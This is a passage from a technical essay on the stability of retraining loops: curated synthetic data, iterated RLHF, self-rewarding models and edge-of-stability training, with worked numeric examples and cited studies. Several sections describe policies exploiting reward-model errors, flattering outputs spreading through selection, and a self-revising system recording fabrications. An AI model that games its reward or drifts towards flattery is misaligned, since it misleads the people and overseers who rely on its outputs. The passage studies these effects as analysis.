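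| 0.001 | 90% | 95% |
| 0.005 | 50% | 81% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 71% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 52% |

In the middle column, the intended state is unstable for the first three values of α, as the linear test predicts. Just below the threshold, the share settles at a small positive value, 1 − α/(1 − e^(−δ)). This value increases steadily as the anchor weight falls, so crossing the threshold does not cause a sudden takeover. Recovery is extremely slow just above the threshold. At α = 0.01, the multiplier is 0.99995, so a small deviation takes about 14,000 rounds to halve.

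In the last column, every loop with anchor data converges to a linearly stable fixed point, including the one that ends at 95 per cent instead of 50. The formula for a recurring push explains the 52 per cent. At an even split, selection adds about 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.25, or 0.00225, to the share every round. The multiplier is about 0.9, so the push accumulates to ten times that, or 2.25 percentage points. With α = 0.001, the pull back to one half is so weak that this approximation is inaccurate and the full equation is needed.

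### Why the proven threshold is so much higher

For a finite number of candidates, Zhao, Fu and Pham prove that the anchored loop has a unique fixed point and converges to it from every start if

α > (K − 1)/K.

With four candidates, as on Midjourney, anchor data would have to make up more than 75 per cent of the data. Ferbach's team had shown that under the same condition the model stays within a bounded distance of the anchor, but had not shown that it converges.

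The two-outcome example needs far less. With K candidates and an anchor that shows only the intended outcome, its exact threshold is

α > (1 − 1/K)(1 − e^(−δ)),

which for K = 4 and δ = 0.01 is about 0.75 per cent, a hundredth of the proven figure.

The gap arises because the theorem's proof bounds how much one round of picking can magnify the difference between any two models. Suppose the models disagree on a share d of their outputs. One can then draw K candidates from each model in pairs, so that each pair differs with probability d. The two picks can differ only if at least one pair differs, which happens with probability at most Kd. Picking therefore multiplies the difference by at most K, and mixing in anchor data multiplies it by 1 − α. The product K(1 − α) is below one exactly when α exceeds (K − 1)/K.

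This argument doesn't depend on the reward, so it holds even for raters who always pick a flattering answer if they see one. With such raters, a rare flattering answer becomes K times as common in one round. As δ grows without limit, the exact threshold in the example rises to (K − 1)/K. For any α below this limit, a strong enough preference makes the intended state unstable and creates a second fixed point. No weaker condition on α and K alone could therefore guarantee a unique fixed point for every reward, but the theorem's condition is much stricter than necessary when preferences are weak.

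Zhao, Fu and Pham don't establish whether loops below their threshold converge. Loops with two outcomes always do, because the larger an outcome's share is in one round, the larger it is in the next, so the loop can't overshoot. Oscillation would therefore need at least three outcomes.

Above the threshold, they also bound the damage from a rating error. If no reward is off by more than η, the model never differs from the one that correct ratings would have produced by more than

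ηρ / (4(1 − ρ)), where ρ = K(1 − α).

The difference here is total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of outputs. With two candidates and 60 per cent anchor data, the bound is η. For the evenly split anchor with δ = 0.01 (η = 0.005, if the error raises one reward and lowers the other), the bound is half a percentage point, about six times the actual shift.

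When the number of candidates is unlimited, their condition depends on the ratings. If the anchor data include some top-rated outputs, any positive α guarantees convergence. If the anchor shows only the intended outcome, the formula in their condition gives a threshold of 1 − e^(−δ), which matches the direct calculation, although their theorem strictly requires the anchor to cover everything the first model can produce. A loop that converges can still shift a lot. The evenly split loop with α = 0.001 satisfies the condition, but an error of 0.01 moves it by 45 percentage points.

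### Rare variants usually die out

The update rule assumes unlimited picks, but a real training set contains a finite number, N. Suppose exactly one pick is flattering and the next model reproduces the frequencies in its training set. With many candidates, the next training set contains e^δ flattering picks on average, or about 1 + δ. The actual number roughly follows a Poisson distribution and is zero more than a third of the time.

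Let s be the probability that the variant never dies out. It dies out only if the line of descent from every one of its copies does, which for Poisson numbers gives

1 − s = e^(−(1+δ)s).

Taking logarithms and keeping terms up to s² gives s + s²/2 ≈ (1 + δ)s, so s ≈ 2δ. With δ = 0.01, the flattering answer disappears in about 98 per cent of runs, even though the linear test predicts its share will grow.

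This is an old result in population genetics, where the variant is a favourable mutation. Charlesworth (2022), in *Fisher's historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio*, traces the method to R. A. Fisher and the approximation to J. B. S. Haldane, and notes that a mutation with a 10 per cent advantage is lost about 80 per cent of the time. Boenkost, González Casanova and colleagues (2021), in *Haldane's formula in Cannings models*, prove the formula for large populations when the advantage is small but well above 1/√N. *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* reports simulations with 200,000 runs for each advantage tested. In these, the mutation's chance of survival is close to 2δ when the advantage is small and falls below 2δ as the advantage grows.

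The linear test correctly predicts that the average number of flattering picks across all runs will grow, and after 100 rounds it has risen from 1 to about 2.7. But only about 3 per cent of runs still have any, and those have around 90 each. As with the Gaussian loop, the average and the typical run move in opposite directions.

This gives less protection when the variant is more common. Fifty copies, or one in 2,000 in a training set of 100,000 picks, have a 63 per cent chance of surviving. If some other fault introduces one flattering answer per round, one of them will take hold after about 50 rounds on average. The variant spreads more slowly when people choose from only a few candidates. With K = 2, its advantage and its chance of survival are both halved.

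Whether extinction is permanent depends on the learner. In a model that copies frequencies exactly, a form that is missing from the sample never returns, as *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) notes for text. Neural networks don't copy exactly, and *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* measured how far they depart from pure resampling. The 2026 paper reports that two kinds of network gave some probability to items they had never seen. These networks lost variety more slowly than resampling predicts, but they also retained spurious variants. Such a network could bring back an unwanted behaviour that had dropped out of its training data, and selection could then act on it again.

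### Raters who disagree or adapt

The models so far assume that everyone shares one preference. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) let one of two groups' reward functions decide each pick, the first group's with probability q and the second's otherwise. They prove that if the two groups' favourite outputs are far enough apart in reward, the generator keeps producing both through repeated retraining, without any real data. As the separation grows, the share of the first group's favourite approaches q.

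The linear test shows how strong the disagreement has to be. Suppose there are two outcomes, and each group rates its own favourite Δ higher. When the first group's favourite is rare, its multiplier is q·e^Δ + (1 − q)·e^(−Δ), which exceeds one only if

q > 1/(1 + e^Δ).

A group that makes 5 per cent of the picks can keep its favourite in the model when Δ = 3, but when Δ = 0.1 the favourite slowly disappears even if the group makes 47 per cent of them. Disagreement among raters therefore protects an intended behaviour if its supporters prefer it strongly or make up about half of the raters, but not if they are a minority with a mild preference.

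Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, also let preferences change. They assume that users come to like what they see, so their taste moves towards the features of the model's average output. Without anchor data, each output with distinctive features then has a locally stable state in which the model produces only that output and users want nothing else. A small deviation from intended behaviour would die out. For example, users accustomed to plain answers would rate flattering ones lower. The same mechanism preserves an unintended behaviour once it is established, so the outcome depends on which basin of attraction the loop starts in.

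With enough anchor data, the system has a single equilibrium and converges to it from any starting point. Their worst-case bounds require a great deal of anchor data, though. If a reward difference of 1 affects choices as much as it does in Ferbach's model, the bound for the generator's update guarantees contraction only when curated data make up less than 1 per cent of the mix, even with users' tastes held fixed.

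### When more curation makes a model worse

In an isolated loop, more curation moves the model closer to what its raters like. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) shows that this can fail when two models train on each other's output. The paper assumes that the pair converges to a fixed point and examines how that point moves when one model gets more curated data.

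The answer has the same form as the formula for a recurring push, x̂ = (I − J)⁻¹b. Curation supplies the push b, and the matrix (I − J)⁻¹ adds up its effects as they pass back and forth between the models. For a single number in a stable loop, this factor is 1/(1 − a), which is positive, so the resulting shift has the same sign as the push. With more than one number, the matrix can change the push's direction enough to lower the reward.

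The worked example pairs a caption writer with an image generator. Curation pushes the captions in a direction that raises the reward, but the reward at the fixed point is lower. That fixed point is also unstable, because each pass through both models multiplies a deviation in one direction by about −1.64, so the pair would never settle there.

The effect doesn't depend on that flaw, as a small change of numbers shows. Describe captions by their clarity, which raters reward, and their level of detail, both measured from the state without curation. Suppose that after one pass through both models

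- next clarity = 0.5 × detail + 1,
- next detail = 0.8 × detail − 1,

where the +1 and −1 are the effect of curation. The multipliers are 0 and 0.8, so the loop is stable. Clarity goes from 0 to 1, then 0.5, 0.1 and −0.22, and finally settles at −1.5. Raters get what they want in the first round, but the loss of detail accumulates and eventually outweighs the gain. A developer who judged the curation after one or two rounds would conclude that it worked.

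Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on two diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10. Simulated raters preferred warm colours from one model and cool colours from the other. Each model trained on 8,000 images a round, half real and half curated. The researchers then added 2,000 curated images for the warm model. They repeated this in six settings that differed in how much data each model took from the other.

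When the warm model took at most 30 per cent of its synthetic data from the cool one, extra curation raised its reward. In a setting where it took more, extra curation lowered its reward. The paper's explanation is that images from the cool model pull the update away from what the warm model's raters want. When both models took most of their synthetic data from each other, neither earned much reward and their colours ended up close to those of real photographs. By round 54 the parameters had almost stopped changing and the rewards had levelled off, so the models still settled, but at a different point.

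The rewards were artificial, and some models ended up producing almost uniform blocks of colour. The extra curated images also reduced the share of real images in the warm model's data from 50 to 40 per cent, so weaker anchoring to real data may explain part of the change. The experiment is sound evidence that more curation need not help, but it gives little indication of how often this happens in practice.

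A simulation with 24 parameters per model gives a cleaner check because the exact answer is known. All the multipliers were below one in absolute value at every coupling strength tested. Curating the first model improved both models when coupling was weak. When coupling was strong, it still improved the first but made the second worse, as the formula predicted.

Ordinary evaluations may miss such side effects. In a further test, Zhang and colleagues paired two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, one for summarising long articles and one for paraphrasing short texts. Each trained only on the kind of text the other handled. Each model's scores hardly changed on its own task but rose on the other's inputs, so a developer who tested each model only on its own task would have seen almost no sign that the exchange had changed it.

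## Reward models and policies retrained in turn

When people select a generator's outputs, their choices go straight into the next training set. RLHF, the standard way of training a chatbot, puts a reward model between people's choices and the chatbot. People compare pairs of answers, the reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developer trains the chatbot, called the policy, to score well on the reward model. When developers repeat these steps, an error in either model can pass into the other, so the linear test has to track both.

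### From one round to a loop

The reward model gives each answer y a score R(y). The usual assumption is that people choose between two answers by the selection rule from the previous section, with R as the reward. Training picks the scores that make the recorded preferences most probable. The developer then adjusts the policy π to maximise the average of

R(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where π₀ is a reference policy, usually a model fine-tuned on example answers. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from π₀, and β is the weight of the penalty on that distance.

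The reward model learned only from the old policy's answers. Optimisation moves the policy towards answers unlike these, especially ones the reward model overrates. Past some point, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse by people's standards, which researchers call overoptimisation. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites a proof that even a reward model with a small training error can produce a policy far worse than the best one.

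Iterated RLHF is meant to prevent this by collecting new comparisons of the current policy's answers, refitting the reward model and optimising the policy again. Meta trained its Llama 3 models in several rounds of a related procedure.

### The Jacobian in four blocks

Let p be the policy's deviation from a fixed point of the loop, and r the reward model's. Near the fixed point, one full round changes them to

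p' = Ap + Br,
r' = Cp + Dr.

A, B, C and D are ordinary numbers if one number describes each model's error, but for real networks they are large blocks of the Jacobian.

| Block | Meaning | What tends to make it large |
|---|---|---|
| A | How much of the policy's error survives a round | Starting each round from the previous policy |
| B | How far a reward error shifts the next policy | A weak KL penalty |
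| C | How far a policy error changes the next reward model | Training the reward model only on the latest policy's answers |
| D | How much of the reward error survives refitting | Reusing old comparisons or old reward models |

An example shows how B depends on the penalty. Suppose two answers are equally good, the reference policy gives each half the time, and the reward model overrates one by δ. The best policy under the penalised score gives that answer with probability 1/(1 + e^(−δ/β)), or about ½ + δ/(4β) when δ is small, so B is 1/(4β). With β = 0.05, B is 5, and overrating an answer by 0.01 raises its share by about five percentage points.

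Without a penalty, the slightest overrating moves the share from one half to one. The retraining map is then discontinuous, so B doesn't exist. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves that the map from rewards to optimal policies is discontinuous in this way whenever several actions tie for best, and that a bonus for randomness restores continuity but sacrifices some reward. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, point out that because of this sensitivity, the convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues generally doesn't apply to RLHF, since it requires the data to respond gradually to the model.

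*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) derives a general formula for C when the developer refits the reward model completely each round. At the best fit, the slope of the reward model's loss is zero. A change in the policy changes the data and therefore the slope, and refitting moves the reward model to where the slope is zero again. Hence C = −H⁻¹M, where H is the curvature of the loss and M is the rate at which its slope changes with the policy. The formula requires a strongly convex loss, which neural networks don't have.

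New feedback can either correct or reinforce the reward-model error that a policy exploits. Gauthier and colleagues call the second case "alignment collapse", and in their tests with small networks it was especially likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people want. For linear reward models, they describe an equilibrium worse than the best achievable one, so the loop can stabilise at a suboptimal policy. They prevented collapse in simulations and when training a one-billion-parameter Llama model by penalising the policy for its influence on the next reward model.

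### An error that grows before it fades

In a made-up example, A = 0.9, B = 5, C = 0 and D = 0.9. Because C = 0, the multipliers are the diagonal entries, so both are 0.9 and the loop is linearly stable. Suppose the policy is exactly right and the reward model is off by 0.01.

| Round | Reward error | Policy error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.0081 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.0066 | 0.146 |
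| 10 | 0.0035 | 0.194 |
| 20 | 0.0012 | 0.135 |
| 50 | 0.00005 | 0.014 |

After n rounds, the policy error is 0.01 × 5 × n × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹. The error can pass from the reward model to the policy in any one of the n rounds, and it shrinks by a tenth in each of the others. Adding up these n possibilities gives the factor n. At first n grows faster than 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ shrinks, and the policy error peaks at about 0.19 after nine or ten rounds.

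The units for the two errors are arbitrary, and they affect the size of the jump from 0.01 to 0.19. They do not affect when the error peaks or the ratio of the peak to the policy error after one round, which is almost four. A developer who stops after four rounds would see the error grow every round and release the model before the error peaked. A developer who stops after ten rounds would release it at the peak. In both cases the measurements would suggest an unstable loop, although every multiplier is 0.9.

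The classic work on this effect concerns fluids. A flow between two plates that slide past each other is stable by the linear test at any speed, but in experiments it can become turbulent at a Reynolds number (a measure of speed relative to viscosity) of about 350. Trefethen, Trefethen and colleagues (1993), in *Hydrodynamic Stability Without Eigenvalues*, trace much of this mismatch to "non-normal" matrices, whose eigenvectors aren't all at right angles to each other. With such a matrix, a deviation in a stable system can grow a great deal in ordinary distance before it decays, which can't happen with a normal matrix. They calculate that these flows can amplify a small but persistent disturbance by a factor of around 100,000, even though every eigenvalue corresponds to decay.

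A recurring push behaves similarly in the RLHF example. If a fault adds 0.01 to the reward error every round, the reward error levels off at 0.1 and the policy error at 5. This policy error is a hundred times the 0.05 that one push causes in the policy a round later. In a system described by a single number with multiplier 0.9, the error would level off at only ten times the push. After ten rounds the policy error is 1.3, about a quarter of its final value.

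Such a loop is also easy to destabilise. If C is slightly above zero, the multipliers become 0.9 ± √(5C), and the loop stops being stable when the larger one reaches 1, at C = 0.002. At that value, a policy error of 0.1 distorts the next reward model by only 0.0002. If the new feedback corrects the reward model instead, with C = −0.01, the policy error peaks at 0.14 after five rounds.

Transient growth can also carry a loop out of its basin of attraction. Trefethen and colleagues demonstrate this with two equations whose nonlinear terms rotate a disturbance without adding to its size. In one setting, the linear part magnifies disturbances at most about sixfold, and those smaller than about 0.0004 die out. Slightly larger ones grow to a size of about 1 because the rotation keeps turning them back into the direction that grows. Doubling the linear growth makes the threshold eight times smaller.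 A stable retraining loop with strong transient growth may therefore have a very small basin.

### Four rounds on AlpacaFarm

Wolf and colleagues ran iterated RLHF on a small policy, the 410-million-parameter language model Pythia-410M, using reward models with 70 or 160 million parameters. They simulated human raters with a "gold" reward model of 7 billion parameters, so they could measure how well a policy did by the raters' standard.

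The instructions came from AlpacaFarm, a dataset for simulating human feedback. In each of four rounds, the policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled the better answer in each pair. A new reward model learned from these labels, and the policy then trained for 6,000 steps with a KL weight of 0.0001. Every 300 steps, the researchers compared the reward model's scores with the gold scores on 2,000 unseen instructions. They repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

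They varied three parts of the procedure, each of which mainly affects different blocks of the Jacobian.

| Choice | Options | Result | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons for the reward model | Latest round, all rounds, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds | All rounds worked best | C, D |
| Reward function | Latest reward model, mean or minimum over all of them, or one with averaged parameters | Little difference with small reward models; mean and minimum gained most from larger ones | D |
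| Starting policy | Original fine-tuned model, previous policy, or a point between the previous round's start and end | The original model was most robust | A |

Overoptimisation tended to decrease over the rounds. In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point exceeded about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive beyond that distance for all three ways of combining comparisons, provided each round started from the original model. The gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores narrowed, but most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

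The gap should narrow if reward errors have multipliers below one, but other explanations fit too. The best method used 1,000 comparisons in the first round and 4,000 in the fourth. Sampling error usually falls with the square root of the sample size, so it would have halved even without any feedback between the models. The larger sample can't be the whole explanation, because results also improved when each reward model used only the latest 1,000 comparisons.

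That version is the cleanest test of the loop because both models started afresh each round, so an error could reach the next round only through the new comparisons. The improvement suggests that these comparisons corrected more errors than they passed on. But the first round's comparisons came from a policy that had not yet trained on any reward model, which leaves only the three later rounds for estimating a multiplier.

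The smaller gains in later rounds are consistent with a loop approaching a fixed point, but they don't show where that point lies. A reward model with 70 million parameters may never match one with 7 billion, in which case some overoptimisation would remain after any number of rounds.

Starting each round from the previous policy gave the worst results. These policies overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Starting from an intermediate point gave steady improvement on average, but the seeds that had overoptimised badly did not recover.

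These policies may have left the basin of attraction of the good fixed point. The seeds ended up in different places under the same procedure, as one would expect near the edge of a basin. The policies' answers had also become less varied, so raters would often be comparing two nearly identical answers, and their feedback would contain little that could correct the policy. Alternatively, the policies may have been recovering slowly. With a multiplier of 0.95, two more rounds remove only about a tenth of an error, so a run of four rounds can't distinguish a policy that never returns from one that returns slowly.

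Starting each round from the original model makes A zero, which also prevents the build-up in the illustrative example. The policy error is then 0.05 after the first round and declines from there. However, Wolf and colleagues note that each round discards whatever the previous policy learned.

The experiment can't show whether iterated RLHF converges to behaviour that people would want on reflection. The gold model's labels define what counts as good, so they can't be biased. If human raters slightly favoured flattery in every round, the gap between their preferences and the reward model could narrow in the same way while the policy became more flattering.

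### Models that reward themselves

In a self-rewarding loop, the policy acts as its own reward model, with no outside ratings. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse a version where the reward for an answer is the log of the probability the current model gives it. With unlimited data, fitting the training loss exactly raises each of the current model's probabilities to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales them to sum to 1, where β is the weight of the KL penalty.

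With two possible answers, each round therefore multiplies the logarithm of their odds by 1 + 1/β. An even split is a fixed point, but because the multiplier is above one, the loop moves away from it towards whichever answer is ahead. With β = 1, a wrong answer that starts at 60 per cent rises to 69, 84, 96 and then 99.8 per cent over four rounds.

Fu and colleagues prove that the influence of a poor starting model fades geometrically over the rounds. They measure this influence by the model's initial lack of confidence, which is the average of 1/(probability of the model's most likely answer). In the two-answer example, this average falls from 1.67 to almost exactly 1, consistent with the theorem, while the wrong answer takes over. The starting model still determines which answer wins. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds "are not aimed at fitting an external true preference".

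Self-rewarding therefore does not reliably produce intended behaviour, though it can help a model whose most likely answer is usually right. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other without outside grounding can end up relying on the same shortcuts, and argues that human preference data remains necessary. Preference data collected once and reused in every round would act as anchor data.

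### A linear recurrence for self-improvement

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, apply a linear model directly to alignment drift under recursive self-improvement, in which a system repeatedly revises its own work. If μ is the average gain in quality per cycle, they write

next drift ≈ L × current drift + L × μ.

This is the scalar loop with multiplier L and a recurring push of Lμ. If L is below one, expected drift converges to Lμ/(1 − L). With μ = 0.02, that limit is 0.02 when L = 0.5 and 0.38 when L = 0.95.

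The recurrence is an assumption. It multiplies old drift by L, and the paper gives no derivation of that step. Elsewhere in the paper, L limits the change in drift in each cycle to at most L times the change in quality. Under that condition, old drift can carry over in full, with a multiplier of one, and steady gains in quality could add as much as Lμ to it every cycle, however small L is.

The experiments used Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on 189 tasks split equally among coding, mathematics and truthful answering. In each of up to 20 cycles, the model received feedback on its answer and a prompt to improve it. The cycles did not change the model's parameters, so this was repeated revision rather than retraining.

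The researchers measured drift with an index that compares each answer with the original one in meaning, format, vocabulary and statistical distribution. The index rose, then levelled off within three to five cycles, at about 0.35 for coding and mathematics and 0.38 to 0.40 for truthful answering. These values are below the alarm threshold of 0.44, which they had calibrated on a small set of tasks. Quality rose by 18 per cent in coding, 17 per cent in mathematics and 4 per cent in truthful answering.

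Sahoo and colleagues never fitted L to these data, and the recurrence doesn't fit them well, even though the levelling off looks like a stable loop. In coding, quality rose by 0.123 over an average of 7.1 cycles, or about 0.017 a cycle. For drift to level off at 0.35 with gains that small, L would have to be about 0.95. Drift would then cover less than a quarter of the distance to its limit in five cycles, but the measured index had already levelled off by then.

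A plateau in this index is also weak evidence of alignment. Correcting a wrong answer counts as drift, and the index can stay level while the answers contain faults. In the truthfulness tasks, average drift stayed below the threshold while the system recorded 170 violations of its rules, more than half of them fabrications. The paper also gives two inconsistent figures for the share of tasks that converged, 27.5 and 91.5 per cent.

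### Estimating a multiplier from measured drift

If a single number describes the loop, three successive versions are enough to estimate a and the long-run drift. In x' = ax + b, subtracting one version from the next cancels the constant push b, so each change is a times the previous one. Suppose measured drift from the intended behaviour is 0, 0.10 and 0.18. The changes are 0.10 and 0.08, which gives a = 0.8 and a long-run drift of 0.10/(1 − 0.8), or 0.5.

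Small measurement errors can change this forecast. If the middle reading were 0.11, a would be 0.64 and drift would level off at about 0.30. If it were 0.09, both changes would be 0.09, so a would be 1 and drift would grow without limit.

Transient growth can make the estimate wrong even when the measurements are perfect. In the RLHF example, the policy error rises from 0 to 0.05 and then to 0.09. From these values, the same calculation gives a multiplier of 0.8 and a permanent error of 0.25, but the true multipliers are 0.9 and the error eventually disappears. The estimate fails because it leaves out the reward error that drives the policy.

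The paired runs suggested earlier for image generators work better, because a constant push affects both runs equally and cancels out when they are compared. Much of the noise also cancels if both runs use the same prompts and random numbers. Altering the policy in one run gives A and C after one round, and altering the reward model instead gives B and D. Repeatedly multiplying the resulting matrix by itself then predicts the transient growth and the long-run behaviour, as long as two numbers describe the errors well enough.

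*Provable and Practical In-Context Policy Optimization for Self-Improvement* (2026) analyzes such pairs theoretically. Two runs share their random numbers, one receives a single shift in reward, and a theorem gives a condition under which the expected gap between them shrinks to zero. The model in this analysis improves its answers within a prompt, without retraining. The same test on RLHF looks feasible for small models. Four rounds took Wolf and colleagues about 35 hours per seed on one A100 graphics processor, so a control and two altered versions with eight seeds each would take about 840 hours, plus scoring time.

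Developers have to measure the reward error on the current policy's answers. *EvoRS* (2026) explains that a reward model can be accurate on a fixed test set and still give a changed policy little useful guidance. A developer who tracked only the fixed test set could therefore record a constant r while the error that affects training grew.

The blocks can also change during training. *Evolving Together, Failing Apart* (2026) reports applying the same five perturbations at successive checkpoints of an agent whose policy evolved together with a bank of skills. One perturbation raised the agent's score from 19.2 to 20.3 at the first checkpoint but lowered it from 47.3 to 37.3 at a later one. Estimates from the first few rounds may therefore not apply to later ones, and a developer would need to repeat the paired runs as the models change.

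## Gradient descent beyond its linear stability limit

Four rounds of iterated RLHF were too few to determine a multiplier. But a single round contains thousands of training steps, and each step is a map from old parameters to new ones. Researchers have measured the multipliers of this map in many real networks, which allows a much closer comparison between the linear test's predictions and actual training.

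### The limit for one training step

Gradient descent lowers a loss L by moving each parameter a small distance against the slope. For one parameter,

x' = x − ηL'(x),

where η is the step size, or learning rate. Near a minimum at 0 with curvature h (the second derivative of L), the slope is approximately hx, so

x' = (1 − ηh)x.

The multiplier is 1 − ηh, and its absolute value is below one when h lies between 0 and 2/η. If h exceeds 2/η, every step overshoots the minimum and lands further away on the other side. If h is negative, the multiplier is above one for every step size.

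With many parameters, the curvature is a matrix of second derivatives, and each eigenvalue has its own multiplier. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a loss whose curvature is 20 in one direction and 1 in the other. At η = 0.09 the multipliers are −0.8 and 0.91, and training converges. At η = 0.11 they are −1.2 and 0.89, so training diverges in the first direction but still converges in the second.

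A network in training has not reached a minimum, so the linear stability test applies to a quadratic approximation of the loss around the current parameters. The largest curvature of this approximation determines the result.

### Curvature that climbs to the limit

The classical advice is to choose η small enough to keep the largest curvature below the limit. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found that the curvature reaches the limit anyway when networks are trained on the full dataset at every step. In one run, a small network learned to classify 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with η = 0.01, which puts the limit at 200. The largest curvature rose until it reached 200. The parameters then began to oscillate in the direction of greatest curvature, and the oscillations grew, as the linear test predicts. After about 215 steps, the oscillations were large enough to make the loss jump.

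But training did not diverge. The curvature stopped climbing and hovered at or just above 200, while the loss fluctuated over short spans but fell over longer ones. The paper named this regime the edge of stability. When the researchers cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 mid-run, the curvature immediately began rising again, because the instability was no longer holding it down, and stopped only at the new limit.

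Smaller steps can keep the curvature below the limit for a whole run, but they make training slower. In one comparison, training took 3,700 steps instead of 1,000. In another network, the curvature rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 when training followed the slope almost continuously, so staying below the limit would have required a step size below 0.0009.

Three years earlier, *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning* (Wu, Ma and E, 2018) measured the largest curvature at the end of training for several step sizes.

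| Step size η | Limit 2/η | Final curvature, FashionMNIST | Final curvature, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 | 53.5 | 198.9 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 39.3 | 39.8 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 19.6 | 19.8 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.9 | 3.6 |

The linear test correctly predicted that these runs would not settle at a minimum with a curvature above 2/η. It doesn't explain why most of them ended so close to that limit when flatter minima were available. There is also no accepted explanation yet of why curvature rises, although Cohen, Kaur and colleagues saw it rise less in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks.

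### How the instability limits itself

*Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022) explains why the swings stop growing. Let x be the model's displacement in the direction of greatest curvature, and y the amount by which that curvature exceeds 2/η.

While x is small, ordinary progress on the loss raises the curvature by ηα per step, where α measures how strongly the two are linked. Each step multiplies x by 1 − η(2/η + y) = −(1 + ηy), so once y is positive, x changes sign and grows in magnitude every step. The quadratic approximation is enough up to this point.

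When x is large, the third-order term in the loss matters. It adds ½x²g to the slope, where g is the gradient of the curvature: it points in the direction in which the curvature rises fastest. Because x is squared, this addition is the same on both sides of the swing and doesn't cancel. Gradient descent moves against the slope, and therefore against g, which lowers the curvature. Writing β for the squared length of g, the two equations are

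x' = −(1 + ηy)x,
y' = y + η(α − βx²/2).

The curvature falls whenever |x| exceeds √(2α/β). It keeps falling until y is negative. Then the swings shrink, and the cycle can start again.

Suppose η = 0.01, the curvature would rise by 0.1 per step without swings, and x is a tenth of √(2α/β) when the curvature reaches 200. In the smooth approximation that Damian and colleagues use, the curvature peaks at about 206 after some 70 steps. The swings keep growing until the curvature drops back to 200, when they reach about 2.5 times √(2α/β). They then shrink as the curvature falls to about 194 and climbs back to 200. The linear test correctly predicts whether the swings grow or shrink in each phase of this cycle, but it can't predict that one phase will follow another.

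The mechanism needs a direction in which the curvature can fall. With only one parameter, the outcome depends on the shape of the loss, as in an example from *Rod Flow* (2026) in which the loss flattens away from its minimum. With η = 1 and a curvature of 2.1, one version of it gives

w' = −1.1w + w³.

Small deviations at first grow by 10 per cent a step, then settle into alternating between about 0.32 and −0.32. If the loss steepened instead, the coefficient of w³ would be negative and the swings would grow without limit, even though the multiplier at 0 would still be −1.1.

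### Predicting the average path

Damian and colleagues assume a single unstable direction. Real networks often have several at once, and the oscillations along them affect one another. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) describe the resulting motion as often chaotic, and they predict its average over time rather than each step.

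With one unstable direction, the average of x is zero but the average of x² is not, so the swings still push the curvature down. For the curvature to stay at the limit, this push must cancel the natural rise, which requires the average of x² to be 2α/β. Substituting this value gives a smooth path, the central flow, which follows the slope of the loss except for the part that would raise the curvature.

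The derivation is informal, but it gives accurate numerical predictions. For an image classifier trained on part of CIFAR-10, the central flow stayed close to the real parameters over thousands of steps, while the path calculated without the swings moved steadily away from them. So an instability that stays bounded can still change where training goes. Cohen, Damian and colleagues list non-smooth network components and very large step sizes among the method's limits.

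Large steps can also complicate the basins of attraction. *The Dynamics of RMSProp Beyond the Stability Threshold* (2026) cites a proof by Liang and Montúfar that gradient descent on certain matrix problems has fractal convergence boundaries. Near such a boundary, tiny changes in the starting point can determine whether training converges.

### Adaptive optimisers and language models

Developers usually train language models with Adam, which adds momentum (a running average of past slopes) and gives each parameter its own step size based on its recent slopes. Its limit, as *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) recounts, is

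(2/η) × (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁),

where β₁ sets how much past slopes count. At the common value of 0.9, this is 19 times the limit for plain gradient descent. It applies to the curvature after Adam's rescaling, so the ordinary curvature can go on rising at the edge. The paper suggests that this combination may be why Adam is so forgiving. But adaptation can also cause trouble of its own. Bock and Weiß showed, according to *Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026), that Adam can cycle without converging even on some quadratic losses.

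*A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) uses a substitute for the largest curvature that takes less compute to measure. The substitute is 2 divided by the smallest step size at which the next training step would raise the loss. In OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, this measure fell early in training and then rose for the rest of it. The learning rate fell over the same period, which raised the stability limit too, so the rise alone doesn't show that the model was at the limit.

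In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly on language models with 43 to 787 million parameters. They took more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 training runs, replaced the loss around each with its quadratic approximation, and simulated further training on the approximation at a range of learning rates.

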